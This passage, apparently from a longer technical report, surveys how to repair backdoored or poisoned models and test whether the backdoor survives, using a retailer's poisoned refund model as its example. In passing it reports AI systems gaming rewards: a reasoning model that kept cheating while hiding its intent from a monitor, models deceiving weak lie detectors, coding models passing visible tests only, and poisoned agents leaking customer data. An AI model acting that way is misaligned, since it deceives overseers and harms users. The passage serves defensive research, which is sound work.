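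Repairing the flaw that lets cheating earn a reward is a more dependable remedy, as the last column of the table shows. Concealment then brings no benefit. A developer can also reward honest reports that a task is impossible. In this example, that reward would have to exceed 0.60, and the developer would have to check some of the reports. After its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks. The company also leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, because changing them could select for concealment.

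Whether this applies to the retailer depends on how it trains its model. If it rewards the model for customer satisfaction and penalises the bad refunds that its monitor catches, undetected bad refunds still earn a reward, so this could apply. If it only fine-tunes on corrected replies, undetected bad refunds earn no reward, though the backdoor may still persist because safety training misses it.

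Experiments with language models partly support Hochberg's model. In one that he cites, a reasoning model lost reward whenever another model read its reasoning and flagged cheating. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intention. In another, models trained against an inaccurate lie detector deceived in over 85% of responses, while those trained against a more accurate one answered honestly. These experiments did not measure the costs in Hochberg's equations, so they do not test his thresholds.

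Hochberg also reanalysed public results from coding models trained with penalties from probes that detect deception. He compared each model's pass rate on a visible test with its pass rate on all the tests, including hidden ones. A large gap suggests code written to satisfy the visible test, though it does not prove deliberate cheating. Of 119 models with low deception scores, 75 had a gap of more than 10 percentage points. Yet stronger penalties were associated with fewer serious failures. Gaps above 30 points occurred in 21 of 29 models trained without a penalty (72%), but in only 13 of 90 trained with the strongest one (14%). Penalties seem to have helped in this setting, but a low probe score did not reliably show which models they had fixed.

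## Testing a repaired model for a remaining backdoor

Suppose the retailer has repaired its model, and 300 new requests containing "per our usual arrangement" produce no bad refunds. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5% ($0.99^{300}\approx0.05$), so the rate for that phrase, on requests like these, is probably below 1%. But the repair may have removed what the model learned from the planted transcripts, or it may only have stopped that learning from affecting the output. When researchers retrained a pirate-speaking model, a planted reply that had seemed to be gone returned. Patcher's near-zero success rates also don't show whether the learning was removed or only suppressed. Most of the evidence on how to tell the difference comes from image classifiers, because training a never-poisoned classifier for comparison takes little compute.

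### Three kinds of purification

Purification changes a backdoored model's weights to lower its attack success rate. It usually relies on a small clean dataset, 0.1% to 10% of the size of the training data according to *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat et al., 2024).

Pruning removes the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) perturbs the weights to find the sensitive neurons, then removes those whose sensitivity exceeds a threshold. The right threshold can depend on the dataset and the attack, which the defender may not know.

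Fine-tuning on clean data trains the model further on correctly labelled examples that lack the trigger. Plain fine-tuning often fails against strong backdoors. Karim and colleagues argue that because a backdoored model has to learn both clean and poisoned data, it ends up in a sharper minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. Some improved versions, such as FT-SAM, therefore steer the model towards a flatter minimum.

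Trigger reconstruction searches for an input pattern that produces the attacker's label, adds that pattern to clean images and trains the model to label them correctly. The search takes a lot of computation, and the pattern it finds may only resemble the real trigger.

### Retraining purified classifiers on a few triggered images

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether purified models had lost their backdoors. The researchers planted backdoors with four attacks, including BadNets and a clean-label attack, and purified the models with five leading methods. They then trained each purified model for five more epochs (passes over the data) on 1,000 images. Between one and ten of these images contained the trigger and had the attacker's label, compared with about 2,500 in the original attack.

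The researchers kept the number of images low because a larger number would plant the backdoor in any model. Even ten BadNets images considerably raised the attack success rate of a classifier that had never been poisoned. They therefore retrained a never-poisoned model in the same way as a control. The table gives averages over the four attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the original training data poisoned. Its last two rows show the researchers' proposed remedy and a repair that uses the real trigger.

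| Model | Attack success before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Pruning (ANP) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuning (FST) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Fine-tuning (FT-SAM) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Fine-tuning (I-BAU) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Trigger reconstruction (BTI) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |

Before retraining, the FST model was indistinguishable from the clean one by attack success rate. Afterwards, the backdoor worked on 94% of triggered images in the FST model and 3% in the clean one. Retraining used the same few triggered images for both, so the FST model must have kept something from the original attack that made the backdoor easy to relearn. Across several network designs and datasets, retraining brought the average attack success rate back to about 82% in models purified with ANP and 85% in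 those purified with FST.

The backdoor did not always return. When 1% of the original data was poisoned, the success rate of the Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, rose only from 0.3% to 0.8% on the model purified with ANP. An attacker may not need to retrain the model, since Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors in purified models by adding small, specially computed perturbations to triggered images.

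### How far a repair moves the weights

To explain the quick return, Min and colleagues used linear mode connectivity, which describes whether a model keeps working as its weights move in a straight line to those of another model. Let $W_0$ be the weights of the backdoored model and $W_1$ those of the purified one. The models between them have weights

$$W_t=(1-t)W_0+tW_1,\qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

At $t=0.5$, every weight is halfway between its two values. The researchers measured the attack success rate at many points along this line. For most purification methods, the rate rose above 20% once the backdoored model supplied more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, the rate was at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored model supplied more than 80%.

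Their explanation is that ordinary purification stops too early. It changes the weights just enough to stop the backdoor from working, and after that the training examples cause little further change. Retraining on a few triggered images can then restore the backdoor. The straight line is only indirect evidence for this, because retraining may not follow that path.

The researchers' remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), gives the training something to correct even after the backdoor has stopped working. At each step, it temporarily moves the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model. It computes the gradient there, on correctly labelled images that include some with reconstructed triggers, and applies that gradient to $W$:

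$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert}\right).$$

The backdoor still partly works at the temporary point, so the gradient keeps pushing $W$ away from it. After retraining, the Blended attack succeeded 33.3% of the time with a short temporary move ($\rho=0.1$) and 0.3% of the time with a long one ($\rho=0.9$). Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.0% to 92.0%.

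PAM took its reconstructed triggers from BTI, whose own repairs failed after retraining, so the difference in results came from how PAM used the triggers. Combining BTI's triggers with FT-SAM's search for a flatter minimum also failed, and the backdoors returned to between 92% and 100%. In these experiments, moving away from the backdoored model mattered more than finding a flat minimum.

### A repair that used the real trigger

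Exact purification requires the defender to know the trigger. Min and colleagues added the attacker's actual trigger to 10% of their clean images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs. After the retraining test, the backdoor worked on 2.2% of triggered images, about the same rate as in the never-poisoned model.

BTI also trains on triggered images with correct labels, but it has to estimate the trigger. By the usual measure, the two repairs looked almost equally good before the retraining test, at 1.5% and 1.3%. Afterwards, BTI's model was at 92.1%. The estimated trigger was close enough to stop the backdoor from working before the test, but it apparently missed some of the features the model had learned.

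Min and colleagues treat exact purification as an ideal because a defender who has only the model doesn't know the trigger. But an investigator who has traced the planted data can read the trigger from it. Once the retailer has found the contractor's transcripts, it can put the exact trigger phrase into new requests, pair each with the correct reply and fine-tune the model on them. If the classifier result carries over to language models, a repair made with the known trigger would last, even though it only changes the existing weights.

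### Retests on harder attacks

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) later found exceptions to both of the durable repairs when testing them against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. After retraining, models repaired with PAM had an average attack success rate of 45%. Fine-tuning on real triggered images with correct labels kept the rate at or below 2.6% for eight of the attacks. But the rate returned to 26.1% for ISSBA, which hides a different trigger in each image, and to 70.8% for Refool, whose trigger looks like a natural reflection.

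Zhu and colleagues attribute failures like these to entanglement. In some attacks, learning the backdoor and learning to classify clean images change the weights in overlapping directions, so a repair cannot easily remove the backdoor without disturbing clean classification. Entanglement doesn't fully explain the Refool result, because Zhu and colleagues put two other attacks, SIG and Narcissus, in the same category, and fine-tuning on the real triggers remained effective against both.

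The retraining also differed between the two studies. Min and colleagues mixed the triggered images with clean ones amounting to about 2% of the training set, while Zhu and colleagues describe adding only 0.02%, or ten images. Triggered images therefore made up a much larger share of Zhu and colleagues' retraining data, which may be why PAM's result on BadNets was 58% in their study and 4% in the original. Zhu and colleagues report that clean models resisted retraining, but their ten-attack comparison includes no figures for a clean model. Some of the 70.8% could therefore come from models learning the trigger during retraining, rather than from a backdoor that survived the repair.

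Their own method, BI-BAU, does not need the trigger. For each clean image, it searches for a small change that makes the backdoored model mislabel the image but preserves its content, then trains the model to label the changed image correctly. This is meant to reverse the weight changes that created the backdoor while preserving those that support normal classification. After retraining, the attack's average success rate was 12.5%, close to the 10.0% for fine-tuning on the real triggers.

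This durability came with a drop in accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%. The researchers also used different settings for different kinds of attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do. When they designed attacks to entangle the backdoor with normal classification even more closely, BI-BAU still kept the attacks' success rate after retraining below 9%, but accuracy fell by almost 18 percentage points. The method is for image models and models that match images with text, so language models would need their own version.

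A review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), suggests that published results often overstate how well defences work. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have improved the results. On ImageNet, only Metasift combined good accuracy with an attack success rate near zero, and it works on the data before the model is trained. Two purification methods, I-BAU and NAD, destroyed the model's accuracy on ImageNet. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences.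 A good published average is therefore weak evidence about any single repair, and a developer has to test the particular model it has repaired.

### Comparing the repaired model with a clean control

The retailer first builds a control by fine-tuning the original language model on transcripts from suppliers it trusts, with the same settings as before. It can then give the control and the repaired model the same requests, with and without the phrase. If the repaired model grants bad refunds no more often than the control and handles ordinary requests equally well, the repair has worked on those requests. If both models learned from transcripts containing a second planted phrase, they would share that backdoor and the comparison would not reveal it.

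The control can also show how much the repair itself harms a model. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied eight defences to classifiers poisoned with BadNets and to "twins" trained in the same way with almost no poison. They accepted a twin as a control only if the attack succeeded on it less than 5% of the time. Seven of the eight defences reduced the twin's accuracy, by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth left the twin unusable. The twins had no backdoor, so removing one cannot explain these losses.

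Without a control, a repair can appear to improve the model. On a widely used benchmark, fine-tuning seemed to raise the accuracy of models poisoned with an attack called WaNet. Xu and colleagues traced this to one line in a configuration file, which kept the learning rate from falling during the original training and left the models undertrained. Three repairs based on fine-tuning raised the WaNet twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points under the original learning-rate schedule, but lowered it by 0.78 points under the corrected one.

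### Measuring how quickly the backdoor returns

Next, the retailer can take copies of both models and fine-tune them on 1,000 honest transcripts plus a few planted ones. It has to use copies because the test may restore the backdoor. The number of planted transcripts matters, as in these invented results:

| Planted transcripts added | Bad refunds, repaired model | Bad refunds, control |
|---|---|---|
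| 1 | 12% | 2% |
| 3 | 80% | 4% |
| 30 | 97% | 95% |

The large gap with three transcripts shows that the repaired model has kept something from the original poisoning, but the test is useless with 30 because the control learns the backdoor too. The retailer should therefore find the largest dose that doesn't teach the control the backdoor and compare the models at that dose, over several runs. If the repaired model learns the backdoor no faster than the control, the repair has probably removed whatever made this phrase easy to relearn.

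Fast relearning is weak evidence that a backdoor survived a repair unless a model that never had the backdoor learns it more slowly. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a language model to suppress a memorised secret, then restored it within one to three steps by training directly on the secret. They conclude that the edit never removed it. But they did not report step counts for a model that had never seen the secret, and such a model might also learn a short text quickly.

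Another way to separate recovery from new learning is to test on material left out of the retraining. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a language model that had unlearned facts about five topics. After researchers retrained it on two of the topics for 1,000 steps, it correctly answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three, so it had recovered little beyond what it was retaught. The retailer could retrain on refunds for kitchen goods and test on refunds for clothing, but it would still need the control, since a clean model might generalise from one to the other.

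All these relearning tests need a known or guessed trigger. Retraining on "per our usual arrangement" doesn't show whether the model still responds to "as Dana confirmed", which the retailer has never seen. If the retailer tests a guessed phrase and the repaired model relearns the bad refund much faster than the control, the retailer has found a remaining backdoor. If the two models learn at the same speed, the repair may have worked or the guess may be wrong.

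Further training without the trigger is a poor test for a remaining backdoor. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, 50 training steps on related text without the secret failed to bring it back, even though a probe could still read the secret perfectly from the model's activations.

### Trying inputs outside the repair set

The retailer should also test requests unlike those it used for the repair. It can vary the product, the language and the position of the phrase, and it can reword the phrase or split it across two messages. If the model uses tools, some tests should be agentic tasks, because safety training on conversations alone has previously failed to remove misbehaviour in such tasks.

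The strength of the trigger can also matter. In their Blended attack, Min and colleagues mixed the trigger pattern into training images at 10% strength and into test images at 20%. A defender who tested only the fainter version found in the training data could underestimate the attack.

If the repaired model passes, the retailer knows that the repair generalises from its training examples to these variations. However long the list is, it could still omit an unrelated trigger.

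### Looking inside the model

Internal probes can find traces that do not appear in a model's output. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a readout that uses a language model's internal state to estimate whether the model recognises a piece of knowledge. Models trained to hide what they knew still scored 0.85 on questions about the hidden knowledge, against 0.30 on questions they could not answer. After researchers used unlearning to remove the knowledge from another model, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to its 0.35 baseline for unknown items. These tests concern knowledge, so the retailer would first have to check that a similar readout can detect its model's backdoor.

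Testers may be able to find a backdoor by inspecting the weights, without the trigger. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) compared the main directions in which poisoned and clean fine-tuning had changed the weights of models that answer questions about images. Most of the directions were within 30° of each other, but one from the poisoned model was typically more than 70° away from all the clean ones. Removing such directions reduced the attack success rate to near zero.

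The researchers then checked four existing repairs, including pruning and clean fine-tuning. After the repairs, at least 93% of the weight change along the suspicious directions, measured by squared size, remained. To find these directions, a defender needs the weights from before the poisoned fine-tuning and a few clean examples, and the retailer may well have both. But the method examines only the few largest directions of change, so it could miss a backdoor spread over many small ones.

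Internal measures and relearning tests can also give conflicting results. Zhu and colleagues used a score that compares a repaired model's activations on triggered images with those of the backdoored model and a clean one. On their scale, a model identical to the clean one scores about 0.12 and the backdoored model about 0.88. For BadNets, models purified with a method called SAU scored 0.17, close to the clean model, but the backdoor returned to 96.9% after retraining. Models pruned with ANP scored 0.62, but the backdoor returned to only 3.6%. The score therefore doesn't reliably show how easily a backdoor will return, and a low one can't replace a relearning test. If either test gives a bad result, the retailer should keep looking for what the repair left behind.

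## Removing the influence of traced data by unlearning or retraining

Once the retailer has identified the 200 transcripts behind the bad refunds, it can try to remove their influence from the model. It can train further on clean data, go back to an earlier checkpoint, or retrain without the transcripts. It can also use unlearning, which changes the trained weights to approximate a model trained without them.

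| Repair | What it needs | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean data | Clean data | Usually a small part of the original training | None |
| Approximate unlearning | The identified examples, and usually the rest of the data | Usually less than retraining | None |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | A checkpoint from before the first planted example, and a record of the data order | Repeating the useful training that came later | No later data has any influence, including planted examples that nobody has found |
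| Retraining without the examples | The rest of the data and the original training procedure | Up to the whole original run | The removed examples have no influence, but any missed ones do |

Goel and colleagues timed some of these repairs on image classifiers, using one graphics card. Retraining took 50 minutes, further training took 10.5 minutes, and three unlearning methods took between 1.8 and 33 minutes.

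In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with 3 or 7 billion weights as customer-service agents in five to six hours on eight A100 processors. Repeating fine-tuning without the poisoned data can therefore take less than a day. Pre-training takes far more computation, and the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that even partial retraining is prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights.

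### Going back to a clean checkpoint

To go back to a checkpoint, the retailer needs to know when the planted data entered training, but doesn't need a list of the planted examples. In the earlier example, the bad refund first appeared between checkpoints 42 and 43 of 64. If the training record shows that the contractor's transcripts entered as one block in that interval, the retailer can load checkpoint 42 and train on the roughly 6,700 honest transcripts that came later. This repeats about a third of the original run.

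If the retailer shuffled its data, checkpoint 42 is not clean. It does not grant the bad refund, but it was already trained on about 130 planted transcripts. Even checkpoint 1 has a 96% chance of having been trained on at least one. The retailer would have to restart fine-tuning from the original language model. When training passes over the data several times, only checkpoints from the first pass can be clean.

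Developers can also prepare for removal by splitting the data. A method called SISA trains a separate model on each part, so that removing an example means retraining only one of them. If the retailer had divided its transcripts at random into 20 parts, the 200 planted ones would almost certainly have reached all 20, and it would have to retrain every model. If it had made one part per supplier, it would have to retrain only the model trained on the contractor's transcripts. According to the survey, developers cannot add checkpoints or data splits after they have trained the model.

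### Further training on clean data

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor from agents that use tools. In their customer-service tests, the trigger was a privacy notice in a customer's record. When the agent read the notice, it sent the customer's details to an outside address and then carried on with the task.

The researchers took agents fine-tuned on data that was half poisoned and trained them further on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also took a web-browsing agent trained on data that was 25% poisoned and trained it further on the same dataset with every malicious example removed. The attack success rate stayed at 100%.

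In the web result, the backdoor still worked fully after training on the cleaned dataset because that training started from the poisoned weights. An agent trained on the same dataset from the original weights would never have seen the trigger.

Both poison rates were much higher than most attackers could achieve, and the customer-service repair used only a tenth of the learning rate that planted the backdoor. More forceful training might have done better, as pirate training did on some sleeper agents. But the backdoor also survived in a third test, where the agent's poison rate was only 5%. The researchers trained this agent with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for completing them. After three passes, its task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in this training, so the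 agent never lost reward for leaking data.

### Unlearning with a complete list

Unlearning methods usually make direct use of the examples to be removed, so they might be expected to do better than clean training. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of them under favourable conditions, with every poisoned example identified. Each method could use up to 10% of the compute of the original training. The researchers used a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a GPT-2 language model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. They tried four kinds of poison:

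- an indiscriminate attack, which lowers the classifier's accuracy on all pictures
- the targeted attack Witches' Brew
- a backdoor in GPT-2, with the word "Disney" as the trigger
- random noise, which hardly affects the model's behaviour but leaves a measurable trace

The table gives results for the image classifier with 750 poisoned pictures, or 1.5% of the training set. The accuracy column is for the indiscriminate attack. The last column shows how many of the noise patterns a test could still detect, at a threshold where it wrongly flags 1% of patterns the model never saw.

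| Method | What it does | Accuracy | Noise detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Gradient descent | Trains further on the remaining data | 87.7% | 2.8% |
| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same, with random noise added to each step | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| CFk | Trains only the last three layers further | 71.2% | 2.7% |
| EUk | Resets the last three layers and retrains them | 49.9% | 2.6% |
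| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the poisoned pictures | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| NegGrad+ | Combines gradient ascent on the poisoned pictures with descent on the rest | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| SCRUB | Moves outputs away from the old model's on poisoned pictures and keeps them close on the rest | 85.5% | – |
| Retraining | Starts again without the poisoned pictures | 89.2% | 1.0% (expected) |

No method matched retraining in both columns. When used against the indiscriminate attack, three methods left the classifier with 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Plain gradient descent recovered most of the lost accuracy but did not reduce the noise trace at all. The eighth method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), shrinks the weights that matter most to the poisoned examples, but it also left much of the noise detectable at every setting the researchers tried.

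The other two attacks also remained at least partly effective. Gradient ascent partly removed the targeted attack but lowered the classifier's accuracy by well over ten percentage points. The evidence on this attack is weaker because it initially worked on only about 29 of 100 chosen pictures. The researchers created the backdoor by giving wrong labels to the 355 training reviews that mentioned Disney, and no method they tried on GPT-2 removed its effect.

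Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the weights further than ordinary data does, so a tenth of the original compute is not enough to move them back. In a simple classifier, removing 384 poisoned examples changed the weights much more than removing 384 random ones. They also suggest that training on clean data moves the weights in directions that do little to undo the poison. In a linear model trained on artificial data, the gradients of clean examples were almost at right angles to the change that would undo the poison.

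The second explanation fits the refund backdoor, because honest transcripts do little to correct it. It fits the indiscriminate attack less well, because clean training recovered about 6 of the 7.6 percentage points that the ResNet had lost. Both explanations are based on models much simpler than the ones that failed.

### Measuring what unlearning leaves behind

The noise test can detect residual influence that does not show in the model's outputs. It has five steps:

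1. Choose some training pictures at random and add a different noise pattern $\xi$ to each. Every number in the pattern comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. Keep the labels and store the patterns.
2. Train the model on the altered dataset, then use the unlearning method to remove the altered pictures.
3. For each original picture, without the noise, compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels. It describes which changes to the picture would raise the loss.
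4. Measure how closely this gradient matches the stored pattern:

$$I=\frac{g\cdot\xi}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

5. Average $I$ over all the altered pictures, and compare the result with the average for fresh noise that the model has never seen.

If the model has no trace of $\xi$, then $g$ does not depend on $\xi$. The product $g\cdot\xi$ is then a sum of independent random terms, and this sum has mean 0 and standard deviation $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$, so $I$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of $I$ over 750 pictures should therefore be close to 0, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{750}\approx0.037$.

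In one run, the average for fresh noise was 0.013. For the stored patterns, it was 0.346 away from zero before unlearning and 0.234 away after noisy gradient descent. Unlearning therefore removed only about a third of the trace, and the rest was still more than six times the typical chance error. The detection rates in the table look small because each picture carries only a faint trace, which becomes clear when averaged over hundreds of pictures.

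The usual test for unlearning is a membership inference attack, which predicts whether a model was trained on an example. The simplest version predicts yes if the model's loss on the example is below a threshold. But a good model also has a low loss on many examples it wasn't trained on. At a false positive rate of 1%, this test could hardly identify the training pictures even before unlearning, so failing to identify them afterwards is little evidence that unlearning worked. More accurate versions require training hundreds of extra models for comparison. The noise test needs only one training run because the investigator knows the exact pattern to look for, and a match with that pattern is unlikely to come from anything else in the data.

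The investigator has to add the noise before training, so the retailer cannot use this test to measure the remaining influence of the contractor's transcripts. It can, however, use the test in a trial run to choose an unlearning method. For text, Pawelczyk and colleagues added the noise to the token embeddings. A method that removes the influence of the noise might still leave a backdoor, so the trial should also include a planted trigger. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", makes a similar case for testing with poison. Such a test checks whether the behaviour is gone, as it would be after retraining, not only whether the model avoids repeating particular outputs.

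### When the list is incomplete

Tracing rarely finds every planted example, so Goel and colleagues studied what they call corrective unlearning, in which the developer knows only a random sample of the manipulated data. They varied the known share from 10% to 100% and tested two kinds of manipulation. One was a BadNets backdoor that added a small white patch to 500 CIFAR-10 pictures (1% of the training set) and gave them all the same wrong label. The other swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs (10% of the training set).

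Retraining worked better against the swapped labels when the researchers had identified more of them. It did not help against the backdoor even when they had identified 80% of the poisoned pictures, because the new model learned the same behaviour from the rest.

Privacy research treats retraining without the deleted data as the gold standard for unlearning. In that setting, the company knows exactly which data to remove because a user has asked it to delete certain records. A developer dealing with poisoned data can remove only the examples found so far, $S_f$. Unless these are all the poisoned examples, retraining produces $A(S\setminus S_f)$ instead of the ideal model $A(S\setminus S_m)$, and an unlearning method that imitated retraining perfectly would also reproduce the backdoor. A better method has to use the known examples to correct the effect of the unknown ones.

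SSD did this for the backdoor with only 10% of the planted pictures, or 50 of them. For each weight, it estimates how sensitive the loss is to that weight on the identified examples and on the remaining data. If the ratio $r_i$ between the two exceeds a threshold, SSD shrinks the weight:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\frac{\lambda}{r_i}\,\theta_i,$$

where the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda=1$ and $r_i=800$, a weight of 0.4 becomes 0.0005. Every planted picture has the same patch and the same wrong label, so 50 of them point to much the same weights as all 500 would.

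SSD did not help with the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor depended unusually heavily on a few weights, with ratios of around 800, while no ratio for the swapped labels reached 200. When the damage is spread over many weights, SSD cannot remove it without harming the rest of the model. SSD worked on the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures by an average of 8.9 percentage points. It was also very sensitive to its settings, and the researchers chose the best of 50 combinations for each result.

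Pawelczyk and colleagues' results further limit the case for SSD, which failed on their noise even with a complete list. They attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial than a simple patch. The refund phrase is more like the patch, but none of these studies tested SSD on a phrase in a language model.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents RELOAD, a newer method that also works from an incomplete list of poisoned data. RELOAD stores the gradient of the total loss at the end of training, then subtracts the gradient on the remaining data to get the gradient on the data to be removed. It takes one step to raise the loss on the removed data, resets the weights most closely tied to that data, and trains again on the rest. In a CIFAR-10 test with 100 poisoned pictures, only 10 of which were identified, RELOAD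 restored high accuracy on the affected pictures even though the other 90 were still in the data used for the final training. The method has no formal guarantee, so a developer would still have to run relearning tests on the result.

### How many planted examples can remain

Experiments by Boisvert and colleagues suggest that retraining can sometimes succeed with a much less complete list. The researchers added different numbers of planted traces (records of an agent's steps) to about 4,000 clean ones and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on each mixture.

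| Planted traces | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1.02% |
| 100 | 97.13% |

If an attacker planted 100 poisoned traces and the developer found 60, retraining without those 60 would be enough, because the remaining 40 had no effect in this experiment. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, however, if an investigator found 400 of the 500 manipulated pictures, retraining on data that still contained the other 100 would bring the backdoor back.

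Two likely reasons for the difference are the number of planted examples and how often they appeared during training. Goel and colleagues' classifier made about 41 passes over its data, so the 100 pictures would appear about 4,100 times in total. The agent made five passes, so the 40 traces would appear 200 times in total. The share of poison in the remaining data does not explain the difference, because the 100 pictures are 0.2% of the remaining training set, while the 40 traces are about 1%. The behaviours also differ in difficulty. The classifier had to connect a fixed white patch with one label, while the agent had to respond to a notice by writing a tool call that contained the customer's details.

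Even within Boisvert and colleagues' study, the number of planted examples needed varied widely. The attack on the web-browsing agent needed at least 225 to work, and with 454 it succeeded 99.1% of the time. In the customer-service setting, 200 planted traces produced a success rate of 47% in a 3-billion-weight model but more than 99% in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. The trigger's wording also mattered. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a 100-token trigger in ordinary language worked 98.2% of the time, while a random string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. A number of planted examples that is safe for one model and trigger could therefore be far too high for another.

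A known safe number would still not tell the developer how complete the list has to be. If the attacker planted $P$ examples and the model can tolerate $k$, tracing has to find a share of at least

$$1-\frac{k}{P}.$$

With $k=40$, the share is 60% for $P=100$ planted traces, 80% for $P=200$ and 96% for $P=1{,}000$. The developer usually does not know $P$, because the list is missing some of the planted examples.

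A screening model that catches most poisoned examples may still leave enough for an attack to work. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages that a teacher model visited while collecting training data, which produced 1,242 poisoned examples. The best of four screening models caught 69.3% of them without flagging any clean examples. Removing those would have left more than 370, well above the 225 at which another attack on a web agent began to work. The researchers did not retrain on the filtered data, so this comparison assumes that the two attacks need similar numbers of poisoned examples.

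An attack success rate of zero also does not show that the remaining traces had no influence. Forty traces alone did not raise the rate, but going from 80 to 100 raised it from 1% to 97%. The first 80 had probably brought the model close to the point at which the backdoor works. If the developer keeps 40 undetected traces and the same attacker supplies 60 more for the next version, the attack could succeed.

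When tracing points to one supplier, the retailer can remove everything that supplier delivered instead of relying on a threshold. This would also remove poison that data inspection cannot isolate. The retailer would lose the supplier's legitimate transcripts, but it can replace those more easily than it can prove that it has found every planted one.

### Filtering data before pre-training

Removing unwanted material from pre-training data before training takes much less compute than retraining later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested how well the benefit of this filtering lasts. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to dangerous biology. They used a list of keywords to flag documents, and in one version of the filter they then used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove.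 The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on biology text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the post-training methods in the comparison. Those methods disrupt a model's activations when the dangerous subject comes up, but they leave the knowledge in the weights. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid this protection, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

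This supports removing data before training over suppressing its effects afterwards. But it is only indirect evidence about poisoning, because the study concerned dangerous knowledge rather than planted behaviour. The filter could remove a whole subject, and its strongest version discarded more than 8% of the pre-training documents to avoid missing any on that subject. Planted documents can look ordinary and cover any subject, so a developer has no comparable list of keywords for finding them.

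The resistance to later training may not carry over to backdoors either. A model that has never learned a field of biology has a great deal to learn, whereas a backdoor is a single association that a few hundred planted examples can teach to a clean model. A developer who has removed one backdoor by retraining therefore still has to screen new training data.
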